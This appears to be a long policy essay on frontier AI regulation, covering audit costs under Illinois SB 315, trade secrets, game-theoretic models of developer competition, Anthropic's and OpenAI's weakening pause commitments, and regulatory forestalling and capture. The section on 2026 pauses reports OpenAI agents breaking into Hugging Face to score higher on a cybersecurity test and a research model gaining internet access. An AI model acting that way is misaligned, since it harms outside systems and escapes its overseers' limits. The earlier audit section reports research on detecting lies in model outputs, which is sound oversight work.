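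Frontier developers also don't pay the full cost again for each similar law. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), companies that already comply in California and New York won't have to spend significantly more on Illinois for over a year. The Illinois audit duty begins in 2028, so its cost can only be estimated. Large developers must also pay a share of the state agency's administrative costs, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains.

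### Secrets and model weights

Auditors may need information that competitors would pay for or attackers could use. A thief who copied a model's weights would get the product of a training run that may have cost more than $1 billion. Notes on training methods could help a rival catch up, and a list of weaknesses in a model's safeguards could help someone get around those safeguards.

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, point out that people have used only ordinary query access to infer how models are built, extract training data and train cheaper imitations. Companies already sell that kind of access to millions of customers, so an auditor adds to the risk mainly by getting deeper access, or by seeing models and records that customers can't.

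Goyal and colleagues tested how much auditors gain from deeper access to a model. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors, then varied each network's size, number of queries and access to the audited model. Extra queries and computing power helped more than access to the model's internals in estimating whether a model treated two groups differently. Internal access was decisive for catching a developer who reported a false answer in place of the model's real one. For detecting lies in the outputs of four large language models, access to one internal layer provided most of the benefit.

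The first two experiments used small, purpose-built models, so the trade-offs could be different in a frontier audit. Still, the results suggest that a company worried about its secrets could sometimes offer auditors more queries and computing power instead of deeper access. This substitution works worst when the auditor needs to rule out deception by the company, so even an honest company may have to grant the access it least wants to give to show that it isn't deceiving the auditor.

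Companies worry enough about leaks to negotiate restrictions even on evaluators they have invited in. Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish, according to two unnamed people cited in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026). The companies feared that evaluators working on their premises would take proprietary information to rivals. The measures under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators and barring evaluators from working inside two companies at once.

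Another person told Reuters that what companies consider crucial intellectual property can overlap with the information needed to judge a model's risk. This makes the trade-secret argument hard for outsiders to assess, because they can't tell whether a redaction in a report hides a valuable training method or an embarrassing test result.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) notes that companies in other industries routinely open sensitive records to financial auditors, potential buyers and penetration testers, who are hired to try to break into a company's systems. The paper suggests letting a few auditors read the most sensitive material on site under a strict confidentiality agreement, or using AI to summarize what auditors can't see directly. Miles Brundage, a former policy chief at OpenAI, runs an institute that promotes such audits, so he has an interest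 in their being practical.

The comparison with financial auditors is imperfect because a thief could run a stolen model, a risk that financial accounts don't carry. But a compliance audit may not require access to the model's weights. To find out whether a company followed its own safety framework, an auditor would mostly need test results, security logs and records of who approved a release. An independent evaluation of how dangerous the model is could require much more access.

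Illinois gives auditors access to whatever is "reasonably necessary" for a compliance audit. It also lets the developer restrict note-taking and copying, redact trade secrets from the published report, and require auditors to read the material on the developer's premises. These protections can't stop auditors from remembering what they read, but they should make a large leak much less likely.

### Delay before release

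For a frontier developer, a delayed release could easily cost more than paperwork. The Future Society assumed that the extra evaluations would take 3 to 5⅓ months, depending on the size of the model. It counted the evaluators' salaries but not revenue lost while customers waited. The release may hardly slip if staff can do most of the evaluation work during training, but it could slip by months if they have to wait for the finished model.

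According to The Wall Street Journal, OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, which is roughly $960 million a week. If a new model would raise that revenue by a hypothetical 5%, each week of delay would cost about $48 million, some thirty times The Future Society's estimate for all compliance work on a model. Some of those sales would come later, but others would go to a competitor. A law that delayed every company equally would cost each of them less.

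This is a reasonable argument against a rule that makes companies wait for an outsider's approval. It is much weaker against the state laws that passed, which let the developer design and schedule its own tests. The Illinois auditor works on a yearly cycle and doesn't approve releases.

### Mistaken findings of breach

An honest company can fail an audit because the auditor is incompetent or the standard is unclear. Amy Bos of NetChoice, a technology trade association, made this point in *Illinois SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), her May 26 testimony to an Illinois House committee. SB 315 told auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but she argued that frontier safety had no such standards, nor a licensing system or an agreed method, so companies would risk fines of up to $3 million for failing to do something impossible.

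Other industry groups agreed. Jeremy Kudon of the American Innovators Network said that no company in the United States was accredited to audit frontier models, according to Beecher Local's *AI safety regulations advance in Springfield, despite industry concern* (2026). Scott Weiser of the Secure AI Project answered that there were ways to audit the companies. In its June 5 letter, *SB 315- Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (Veto Request)* (2026), CCIA warned of inconsistent evaluations and asked Illinois to study whether audits were feasible before requiring them, as Virginia had decided to do.

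The trade groups were right that audit standards were missing. Brundage and colleagues, who want more audits, also wrote in January 2026 that no accepted and sufficiently detailed set of criteria existed. Latham & Watkins expect a shortage of auditors too, since accountants may know little about AI safety and AI safety researchers may never have done a formal audit. The groups' claim that the duty was impossible is less convincing, because the law gives auditors and companies about a year and a half from its signing to prepare, and people are more likely to write standards and train auditors once they know that companies will have to buy audits.

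A mistaken finding does more harm if it leads to a penalty, but the Illinois auditor can't fine anyone. The auditor reports whether the company "substantially complied" and describes any material deviations and the reasons for them. Only the attorney general can seek a penalty, and the company can defend itself in court, so it is much less likely to be wrongly fined than to receive a mistaken finding.

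The finding could still damage the company by itself, because the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. Brundage and colleagues recommend letting companies correct factual errors in a draft, put their objections on the record, and take unresolved disputes to arbitration or a similar process. The audit provisions in the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), filed on May 19, contain no such procedure, though a company could ask for one in its contract with the auditor. Including the procedure in the law would have met part of the industry's objection while keeping the audit.

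In her testimony, Bos also criticized parts of the bill that are hard to find in the May 19 amendment. She objected to a ban on releasing models that posed an "unreasonable" catastrophic risk, asking whether a 0.1% chance would count, and to a vague definition of risks to children. The amendment's definitions don't mention child safety, and its section on safety frameworks doesn't include the ban.

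In a June 2 letter that no longer made either complaint, Bos (2026) asked Governor Pritzker to veto the whole bill or, if he saw merit in the rest, to strike only the audit section. That would have left in place the duties to publish a framework, follow it and report incidents. The request shows that NetChoice objected most to the audit. It doesn't prove that the group was content with the other duties, because a lobbyist who expects to lose will try to save something.

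### Documents that reach a courtroom

Illinois doesn't let private citizens sue a developer for violating SB 315. But someone who claims that a model injured him can sue under ordinary liability law, and American courts can order a company to hand over relevant documents. If an audit report had described weak controls a year before the accident, the plaintiff's lawyers could use it to argue that the company knew about the problem and failed to fix it.

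Illinois requires the company to keep an unredacted copy of the report for as long as the model is in use and for five years after that. The May 19 amendment exempts audit papers held by the state from public-records requests, but this doesn't by itself stop a judge from ordering the company to produce its own copy. Goyal and colleagues mention a wave of lawsuits over harms from chatbots, so a developer has good reason to take the risk of such an order seriously.

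Legal risk can also be a reason to hire auditors. According to Fortune (2026), which interviewed Brundage, a leading developer that went public without having auditors assess its models could face shareholder lawsuits or action by the Securities and Exchange Commission if something then went wrong. A favorable audit would help the company show that it had been careful, but an unfavorable one would help only if the company fixed the problems.

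Some of this legal cost benefits the public. If a company ignored a known danger and hurt people, its victims should be able to prove it. The stronger objection is that fear of lawsuits may discourage employees from writing down their doubts, which would make the company's testing worse. Legislators could reduce that risk by barring the use of candid audit papers as evidence in some lawsuits, but that would make it harder for injured people to prove their cases.

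### When an honest company would oppose a law

A simple model brings these costs together. An honest company, meaning one that keeps its promises, opposes a law when

A + qF + L + V > B

Here A is the cost of audits and reporting, including any delay they cause. The chance of a wrongful finding is q, and F is what it would cost in fines, lost business and legal trouble. L is the expected loss from information reaching a competitor, a thief or a plaintiff's lawyer. V is the option value the company gives up, which may be large if it fears that a rival will pull ahead. B is what the company gains when the law binds its rivals and makes customers and investors more willing to trust the company.

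The numbers below are invented and are in millions of dollars a year. The two companies differ only in how much they value the freedom to drop the practice later.

| | Company with high option value | Company with low option value |
|---|---|---|
| Audit and reporting (A) | 10 | 10 |
| Wrongful findings (qF): a 2% chance of losing 100 | 2 | 2 |
| Leaks (L) | 5 | 5 |
| Option value (V) | 20 | 5 |
| Total cost | 37 | 22 |
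| Benefit (B) | 25 | 25 |
| Position | Opposes | Supports |

Both companies keep their promises and would face the same law, but a legislator who saw only their letters might conclude that the first company had something to hide.

The two companies would also react differently to amendments. Making the audit free would not win over the first company, because its costs would fall only to 27, still more than its benefit of 25. The second would switch to opposition if the chance of a wrongful finding rose above 5%. Clear auditing standards could therefore decide the second company's position but not the first's.

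The benefit of being checked depends on how thorough the check is. A company that keeps auditors away from its internal records lowers the risk of leaks but gives investors less reason to trust the result. A company might also support a bill that would do it more harm than good if it expects a worse one otherwise.

A dishonest company faces all these burdens and also the risk that the audit will find real violations. It would then have to start following the practice it promised, pay penalties or admit that its promise was false. Dishonest companies are therefore likely to oppose checks more often than honest ones, but how much more often depends on the check.

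### What opposition reveals

Suppose that half of all companies are honest and keep their promises, and that 60% of honest companies and 90% of dishonest ones would oppose a costly, badly designed audit bill. With 100 companies of each type, 90 of the 150 opponents would be dishonest, or 60%. Learning that a company opposed the bill should therefore raise the probability that it is dishonest only from 50% to 60%.

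Suppose instead that the audit is cheap and secure, so that only 20% of honest companies oppose it, against 80% of dishonest ones. Of the 100 opponents, 80 would be dishonest, so opposition would raise the probability that a company is dishonest to 80%. These percentages are invented too, since nobody has measured the real rates, but they show why it matters whether a company's complaints about cost are true. Opposition is weaker evidence of dishonesty when the complaints are reasonable, because honest companies are then more likely to object too.

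Support can be more informative than opposition. In the first example, 40 honest companies and only 10 dishonest ones support the costly bill, so knowing that a company supports it lowers the chance that the company is dishonest from 50% to 20%, a much bigger change than opposition produced. The change would be smaller if dishonest companies often supported bills they expected to weaken later or use against competitors.

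Repeated opposition is also weaker evidence of dishonesty than it looks. If each act of opposition were independent, opposing three costly bills would raise the probability that a company is dishonest to about 77%. But an honest company that highly values its freedom to change course would probably oppose all three for that reason, so the second and third letters of opposition add little evidence.

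### Which costs could matter in Illinois

SB 315 is a good test of the cost argument because it requires a yearly audit. Its fines are tiny for a company the size of OpenAI. The maximum for a repeat violation is $3 million, which OpenAI takes in about every half hour at $50 billion a year. A hundred violations at that maximum would cost about $300 million, or 0.6% of its yearly revenue. An honest company would have little reason to expect fines anywhere near that total.

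The audit itself also looks affordable. If it cost $10 million a year, several times The Future Society's estimate for all compliance work on one model, it would equal 0.02% of OpenAI's revenue. The audit duty exempts companies below the revenue threshold, and it still applies to a large developer that leaves Illinois but deploys its models there. These provisions weaken two warnings that NetChoice repeated from the fight over SB 1047, that the rule would hurt startups and drive developers out of the state.

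Damage to a company's reputation could be far more expensive. According to Reuters, the leading AI companies are seeking trillion-dollar valuations in possible stock-market listings. If an audit report accusing a company of breaking its own safety framework reduced a $1 trillion valuation by 1%, shareholders would lose $10 billion, more than 3,000 times the maximum fine. With a 2% chance of such a report being wrong, the expected loss would be $200 million. Both percentages are guesses, but they show how a law with small fines could still worry a large company. A good report might also raise the valuation.

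A serious leak could also cost billions, though the protections in the Illinois law make one less likely. In their letters to Pritzker, neither NetChoice nor CCIA estimated the cost of leaks or reputational damage, or mentioned trade secrets. They wrote about missing standards, compliance costs and investment. They may have had other worries, but a large developer could easily afford most of the costs they emphasized.

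OpenAI and Anthropic, which would both have to pay for audits, supported SB 315 as it went through the legislature, the Daily Herald reported. They may have had other reasons, such as hoping that the states' similar laws would become a national standard, but their support is hard to reconcile with the claim that no company could realistically comply.

The law also leaves companies much of their flexibility, since a developer can still weaken its safety framework at any time. Until it does, it must follow the existing framework, and an auditor will check whether it has. How much this restriction disadvantages a developer depends largely on what its competitors are doing.

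## Competition and the wish to keep promises revocable

A developer that delays a model to finish safety tests may lose customers and investors to a rival that releases early. Companies often cite this pressure to explain why they can't promise more. By itself, though, the pressure is a reason to want a binding rule, because a rule can delay the rival too.

### A game between two companies

Two developers, A and B, each choose whether to be careful or to take less care and release sooner. In the table, the first number is A's payoff and the second is B's. The numbers are invented and cover everything a company values, including avoiding a disaster.

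| | B is careful | B cuts care |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 60, 60 | 20, 80 |
| A cuts care | 80, 20 | 40, 40 |

Whatever B does, A gains 20 by taking less care. It gets 80 instead of 60 if B is careful, and 40 instead of 20 if B isn't. B is in the same position, so both take less care and get 40 each, although both would prefer the 60 they would each get if both were careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied the term to the AI companies.

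A one-off promise changes little here, because each company still gains 20 by breaking it. A binding rule works if the expected penalty (the penalty for a violation multiplied by the chance that regulators catch it) exceeds 20. Each company then does better by being careful and gets 60 minus the cost of being checked. Each should support the rule if checking costs it less than 20.

The fines in the three state laws are probably too small to have this effect by themselves. At the hypothetical $48 million a week used earlier, skipping a four-week test would be worth about $190 million to OpenAI, while the maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million.

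### Why a company might still resist

The rule may not cover A's toughest rival. If A must be careful while B is free to be careless, A gets 20, less than the 40 it would get with no rule. Suppose A thinks there is a probability k that the rule will really bind its toughest rival. Its expected payoff is 20 + 40k, minus what it loses by being checked. If that loss is 10, A should support the rule only if k is above 75%.

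A company worried about Chinese developers, or about an American rival that ignores the law, could therefore oppose a rule that it would welcome if everyone obeyed it. Even so, a country need not wait for a treaty. The AI Futures Project's forecasters had proposed an international agreement to slow AI development, but their *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that it may be good to start with domestic regulation. Domestic rules put a country at less of a disadvantage if its own companies are each other's closest rivals.

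A company may also expect to win the race. Suppose that when both companies take less care, the leader gets 70 and the other gets 10. A company with an even chance of leading expects 40, so it prefers the rule, which gives it 50 after the cost of being checked. It prefers the race only if it thinks its chance of leading is above two-thirds. Both companies can believe this even though at most one can be right, and the people who run frontier developers are probably confident.

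Being free to drop a practice can be worth a lot to a company even if it rarely does so. For example, a test might cost a company $10 million a year and bring it $25 million in trust and avoided accidents. In one year out of five, following the test's results means holding back a model while a rival releases, which raises that year's cost to $100 million. A company that can skip the test in the bad year gains an average of $12 million a year, while one that must always follow it loses an average of $3 million. The $15 million difference is the yearly option value, and a company might oppose a law to preserve it even while following the practice four years out of five.

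This is a poor bargain for the public, because the expensive year is likely to be the one in which the test finds something dangerous, and the company would then drop the practice just when it was most useful. The $100 million figure also depends on the rival being free to release. If the same law made the rival wait, the expensive year would cost the company much less, and it would have less reason to want a way out.

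A company may also have a more respectable reason to keep its promise revocable, which is to deter a rival from cutting care. Because the companies play this game repeatedly, A can promise to be careful for as long as B is. If B cheats, it gains 20 once and then loses 20 in every later round, when both companies cut care. B gains nothing overall by cheating if it gives each round at least half the weight of the one before. This deterrent works only if A can see whether B is cutting care and B expects the race to continue. Neither condition can be relied on in AI, because much of the relevant work happens inside companies, where rivals can't easily see it, and a developer that expects the first self-improving system to settle the race has little reason to fear later rounds.

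### Anthropic's pause commitment

Anthropic has made its promises depend more and more on what its rivals do. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) committed to pause scaling or delay deployment whenever its ability to build more capable models exceeded its ability to make them safe. It also excluded other companies' models from the baseline it used to measure the risk its own models added. It wrote that another company's model posing a catastrophic risk "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to."

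Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, trace how the exceptions in Anthropic's safety policy grew. The 2023 version let the company loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, from October 2024, had a much broader exception in a footnote.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), which took effect that May, kept the footnote saying that Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if another developer passed one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards and this posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic reasoned that its own models would then add only a little to the total risk. If it did lower its safeguards, it promised to acknowledge the overall danger and press the U.S. government for regulation. The main text still said that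 Anthropic would pause training if its security was inadequate for a model's capabilities.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective February 24, dropped the general promise to pause. It listed one set of precautions that Anthropic would take regardless of what its rivals did, and a stronger set that Anthropic recommended to the whole industry. Anthropic wrote of the stronger set that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

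| Policy | If Anthropic's safeguards aren't adequate | If a rival is less careful |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Pause scaling or delay deployment | No relaxation except in an "extreme emergency" |
| May 2025 | Pause training until security is adequate | May lower its safeguards, but must say so and press for regulation |
| February 2026 | Delay highly capable models if clearly ahead, or if all relevant rivals have strong safeguards | Keep existing protections, with no promise to meet the stronger industry-wide standard |

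Anthropic's first remaining promise to delay applies only while it believes it has a significant lead. The second applies only if it has strong evidence that every competitor with a similarly capable model can show that catastrophic risk is under control. Anthropic admits that it often won't know enough about its rivals to be sure whether either condition is met. It makes no promise to delay in a close race against a careless rival, where the pressure to cut corners would be greatest.

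Anthropic's main reason is the one in the two-company game. It argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. It added that this situation "has not yet arisen" but looked likely enough to prepare for. So Anthropic gave up the promise before it became hard to keep, much as option value theory predicts.

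Anthropic (2026) gave three further reasons in a post explaining the change. Its tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, which made it hard to persuade other companies or governments to act. The political climate had turned against regulation. And one company alone might not be able to build the safeguards for more capable models. It cited a report by RAND, a research organization, which found that security strong enough to stop the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

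That last reason seems persuasive for the most extreme safeguards, but it doesn't justify dropping every unilateral pause. Anthropic says it introduced its existing protections against biological and chemical misuse, known as ASL-3, alone and at reasonable cost. An inability to build a safeguard can also be a reason to pause. The case for going ahead depends on the further claim that the world is safer with Anthropic near the front of AI development, which outsiders can't easily test and Anthropic has an obvious interest in believing.

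Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first but came to view it more favorably. They argued that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it could trigger a pause. They thought it better for the company to be honest about its constraints than to leave in place a promise it wouldn't follow. They also noted that Anthropic had not lowered any existing safeguard and had added regular public reports on the risks of its models, including some models it uses only internally. They worried that other companies would copy the weaker promises without the extra reporting.

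The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was less forgiving. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he described the change as abandoning many commitments, including one not to go ahead if doing so would be dangerous. He pointed out that Holden Karnofsky, who argued for the new policy, had not worked at Anthropic when it made the earlier promises. A voluntary commitment lasts only if the people in charge still support it when it becomes hard to keep.

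Anthropic also made a smaller change in May 2025, when it narrowed its ASL-3 security standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders, meaning employees with access to the systems that process model weights. It activated ASL-3 the same month. It said that so few employees could steal a model that they hardly affected the risk. This may be right, but a company subject to a fixed legal standard would have had to persuade a regulator of it.

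### Similar clauses at other companies

OpenAI added a competitive exception to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. It said it "may adjust" its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards". Its conditions for doing so were that it would rigorously confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective. Fortune (2025) reported that critics singled out the clause when the framework appeared.

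The conditions make the clause much better than an unrestricted one, especially the duty to announce an adjustment. But OpenAI decides whether it has met them, and the third condition allows the same error as Anthropic's old footnote. Suppose one careless release creates a 1% yearly chance of disaster, and five other companies then relax their safeguards, each adding 0.3 percentage points. Each can say that it added little to the existing danger, but together they raise the risk to 2.5%. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* describes a "vicious cycle" of this kind, in which looser commitments speed up AI development and faster development encourages companies to loosen their commitments further.

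Google DeepMind and Meta used related reasoning in the frameworks they published in February 2025. Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Meta defined its danger thresholds by whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, so a capability that rivals' models already offered might not meet the threshold.

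OpenAI and Anthropic also keep their broader promises separate from the documents they use to comply with the law. OpenAI called its Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach, including practices that go beyond legal requirements, and wrote a separate Frontier Governance Framework for specific legal duties. Anthropic has a Frontier Compliance Framework for the same purpose. The companies may use separate documents because the laws define catastrophic risk differently than they do. Keeping them separate probably also lets each company revise its more ambitious promises without changing the document that a state attorney general can enforce.

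The wish to keep promises revocable helps explain which laws these companies accepted. The state laws that passed let a company rewrite its own framework if a rival pulls ahead, whereas SB 1047 would have imposed a standard of care that the company could not change. A company that expects that it will need to change its promises will find the later laws easier to accept, though other differences between the bills could also explain why OpenAI and Anthropic were more willing to support them.

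### The critics and the companies' reply

On November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic first sold shares to the public, the Center for AI Safety and others published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It accuses Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first. The signatories say that Anthropic used its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff "even as it has quietly weakened its safety pledges", and that it lobbied for self-serving regulation. They conclude that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company".

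*AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 people had signed within a week. Early signatories included the economist Oliver Hart, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the mathematician Peter Scholze. Others want faster AI development, and some run or helped found other AI companies. Such a varied group is unlikely to agree on what Anthropic should have done instead.

The accusation that Anthropic quietly weakened its pledges is correct for the promise to pause, but "quietly" is harder to defend because Anthropic published the new policy with a long explanation. The word fits the earlier footnote better. Williams and Freund found that many people had thought the promise was binding and that Anthropic had not corrected them, although the exception had been in the policy since 2024.

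Some employees have made a similar complaint about the AI race as a whole. Jacob Coxon, who had done research at both Anthropic and OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. According to Fortune (2026), he said the two companies were more focused on beating each other and their foreign competitors than on safety. His account supports the competition explanation but doesn't show whether either company could have acted differently on its own.

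The companies reply that stopping alone would do little good. Semafor reported that an Anthropic executive told TIME it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". The chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators. Anthropic has also said that a pause would need the leading developers to take part and a credible way to show that they had slowed, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told the magazine that he didn't think Anthropic's statement was a genuine call to slow down.

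One way to judge a company's sincerity is to look at the laws it asks for. If careless rivals really prevent a company from being careful, it should want a rule that binds them. Williams and Freund made this point about Anthropic in early 2026, when they thought it was advocating for less than its own reasoning implied. Anthropic's February policy said the best arrangement would probably be for third parties to decide whether each developer's safety arguments were adequate, but none of the state laws it had supported by then would have given anyone that power. By the autumn, Anthropic and OpenAI were both asking for mandatory rules.

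### Pauses and delays in 2026

In the simple game, no company is ever careful alone. OpenAI and Anthropic both were in 2026, at least for a few weeks.

OpenAI's pauses followed accidents. In July, its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the breach had forced the company to pause model training, Axios reported. On August 18, OpenAI announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1 after a research model gained limited internet access.

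Self-interest may be enough to produce short pauses like these after a visible failure. A company that carries on as before after a security failure risks another break-in, lawsuits and damage to its own systems. In the game, an accident can lower the payoff from carelessness so much that being careful is the better choice even if rivals keep going. Self-interest is less likely to produce a pause before anything goes wrong.

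Anthropic's delay is stronger evidence of restraint because no accident prompted it. On November 30, Dario Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said Anthropic wanted time to better secure its model weights and improve alignment, meaning how reliably a model acts as its developers intend. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from work on more capable models to safety projects, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026).

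*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei calls six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He also says American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If the lead is within that range, six weeks would use up about an eighth to a quarter of it. Chinese competition is therefore a weak reason to refuse a delay of a few weeks, though it may be a good reason not to stop for a year.

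Anthropic's written policy probably didn't require the delay. With rivals only months behind, the company could hardly have had clear evidence that no competitor would soon match it, and it did not say that every competitor had strong safeguards. It did more than it had promised, which counts against the view that it abandoned its pause commitment simply to avoid ever pausing. A newly listed company may gain from looking careful, but moving more than 100 specialists and starting a major training run late are expensive ways to do that, so they are better evidence than another promise would be.

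The AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, or roughly 5 to 7% of the six weeks. This supports the companies' claim that one developer can't do much to slow AI by stopping alone. The estimate doesn't cover other possible benefits of the delay, such as better security, which could prevent a theft even if dangerous models arrive almost as soon.

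Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, called that summer's temporary changes of pace a good first step, but told Fortune (2026) that he wanted predictable and verifiable pacing across all the leading companies, "not just ad hoc decisions to slow down". A rival can't safely match a pause it can't check, or plan around one that the company's leaders can end whenever they choose. Anthropic (2026) said in April that it remained free to pause whenever it thought a pause appropriate, and it is equally free to resume.

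## The charge that promises are used to delay or shape the law

A company may benefit from a safety promise it can withdraw at any time if legislators treat the promise as a reason not to pass a law. Critics accuse AI companies of using promises to forestall laws in this way. They also accuse the largest developers of regulatory capture, in which a company backs a law because the law will hurt its rivals more. In both cases the company would be using safety for its own ends, but a company trying to forestall a law would probably oppose binding rules, while one seeking capture would probably ask for them.

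### How voluntary measures can forestall a law

The theory of forestalling comes largely from research on pollution. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) starts from the fact that political campaigns are expensive. People who want a law have to organize and press legislators, and they will do so only if they expect to gain more than the campaign costs. By cleaning up voluntarily first, firms can leave the public with too little to gain from a law to make a campaign worthwhile.

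Suppose a law would be worth 100 to the public and campaigning for it would cost 30. If companies do nothing, the public campaigns and ends up with 70. If companies adopt voluntary measures worth 75, a law would add only 25, so nobody campaigns. The public then has 75, more than it would have had after winning its law. The companies also gain if the measures cost them less than the law would have.

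Maxwell and colleagues identified conditions under which the company and the public both benefit when a company makes a promise to avoid a law, once the cost of influencing policy is included. Showing that a company had this motive would therefore not prove that the public lost anything.

They also tested whether firms respond to the threat of regulation, using data on toxic chemical releases, with membership in conservation groups as the measure of that threat. When membership rose, firms cut their releases. This is good evidence that firms respond to pressure, but weaker evidence that they were trying to prevent a law, because a larger conservation movement can also organize boycotts or bring lawsuits, and firms might have cut releases to avoid those.

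The public's gain depends on the measures being as valuable as they seem. Suppose campaigning would get the public measures worth 70. If companies appear to offer 75 but deliver 40, the public doesn't campaign and ends up with 40. American manufacturers have had to report many of their toxic releases since the late 1980s, so outsiders could see whether a factory had cut them. When AI companies made their first promises in 2023, no comparable law required them to report on their safety testing.

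The clearest signs of AI companies forestalling regulation are two letters in which OpenAI offered voluntary arrangements as a reason for California to require less. In August 2024, OpenAI cited the White House commitments as evidence of federal progress while opposing SB 1047. A year later, it asked the state to accept a voluntary agreement with a federal agency as compliance with SB 53.

Showing that the promises delayed a law is much harder. Newsom's main objection to SB 1047 was that it ignored dangerous small models, and he signed SB 53 a year later. By then the promises had given legislators a template, since SB 53 requires large developers to publish the kind of framework that several of them already had. The template may have weakened the law, but it also made the law easier to pass.

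Governments may also have turned to promises because they could not pass a law. Lyon (2000), in *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, studied programs in which a government gives firms modest technical help and good publicity for meeting environmental goals. Earlier papers had treated such programs as a cheap way to preempt regulation. In Lyon's more general model, they may be weak tools that governments use when political opposition makes a tax impossible. The White House commitments could be an example, because President Biden could get companies to sign them without a vote in Congress. If Congress wasn't going to act, the commitments did not delay or prevent a federal law, and the public was probably slightly better off with them.

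The theory also predicts that companies will promise less when a law becomes less likely. In the example above, if campaigning cost 60 instead of 30, voluntary measures worth just over 40 would be enough to prevent a campaign. Anthropic's decision to drop its general promise to pause in February 2026 fits this prediction, since one of its stated reasons was that the political climate had turned against regulation. But Anthropic had endorsed SB 53 five months earlier and went on to support the Illinois audit law, which a company trying to avoid binding rules would be unlikely to do.

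### Raising rivals' costs

A company can profit from a rule that costs it money if the rule costs its competitors more. Economists call this "raising rivals' costs". Steven Salop and David Scheffman set out the theory in 1983. The rivals have to charge more, spend less on research or leave the market, and the company gains some of their customers.

Fixed costs have this effect even when a rule treats every company alike. A $10 million yearly audit would be a trivial expense for OpenAI but would take 2% of the revenue of a company with $500 million in sales. If OpenAI earned more than $10 million in extra profit from customers its smaller rivals lost because of the audit, the rule would leave it better off.

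OpenAI faced this charge in August 2026, when it asked California to strengthen SB 53. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the company wanted the law to require developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing, and to adopt stronger cybersecurity throughout development. OpenAI had just tightened its own controls after its models broke into Hugging Face, and said that doing so had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

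Darren Kimura, who runs AI Squared, a company that specializes in controlling AI systems, told Fortune that such rules could create a "moat" protecting established companies. Smaller developers would have to pay for staff, technology and internal reviews, which would slow them down. OpenAI had made the same point to Newsom a year earlier, when it wanted fewer state requirements. It argued that large firms could absorb compliance costs, but "early-stage teams often cannot".

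This complaint is fairly weak when applied to startups, because SB 53 exempts them from its main duties. It would be much stronger if California lowered the revenue threshold. The more immediate effect would be on OpenAI's large competitors. Any without similar monitoring would have to pay to build it, while OpenAI had already paid for much of its own.

But any useful safety law raises costs most for the companies that have done least. If monitoring during training prevents break-ins, a rule that makes careless developers pay for it serves its purpose, even if OpenAI profits. Kimura also thought the proposal could both give OpenAI a competitive advantage and provide necessary protection. The charge of capture is most persuasive when a requirement burdens rivals without reducing the risk, or when a cheaper requirement would reduce it just as well.

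### Telling the two apart

A critic who can use both theories can explain anything a company does. The critic could call OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047 an attempt to forestall regulation, and its request for a stricter SB 53 an attempt at regulatory capture. Both explanations might be right, since a company's motives can change, but no one can test them together unless the critic says in advance which one applies and what behavior would count against it.

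The details of the law a company asks for are more informative than whether it asks for one.

| | A company that is forestalling wants | A company seeking capture wants |
|---|---|---|
| A binding law | None, or a weak one | One that costs its rivals more |
| Who is covered | As few companies as possible | Smaller rivals and newcomers too |
| Who writes the standard | Each company, for itself | The leading companies, for everyone |
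| Who pays | Nobody, or the taxpayer | Every developer, at a similar fixed cost |

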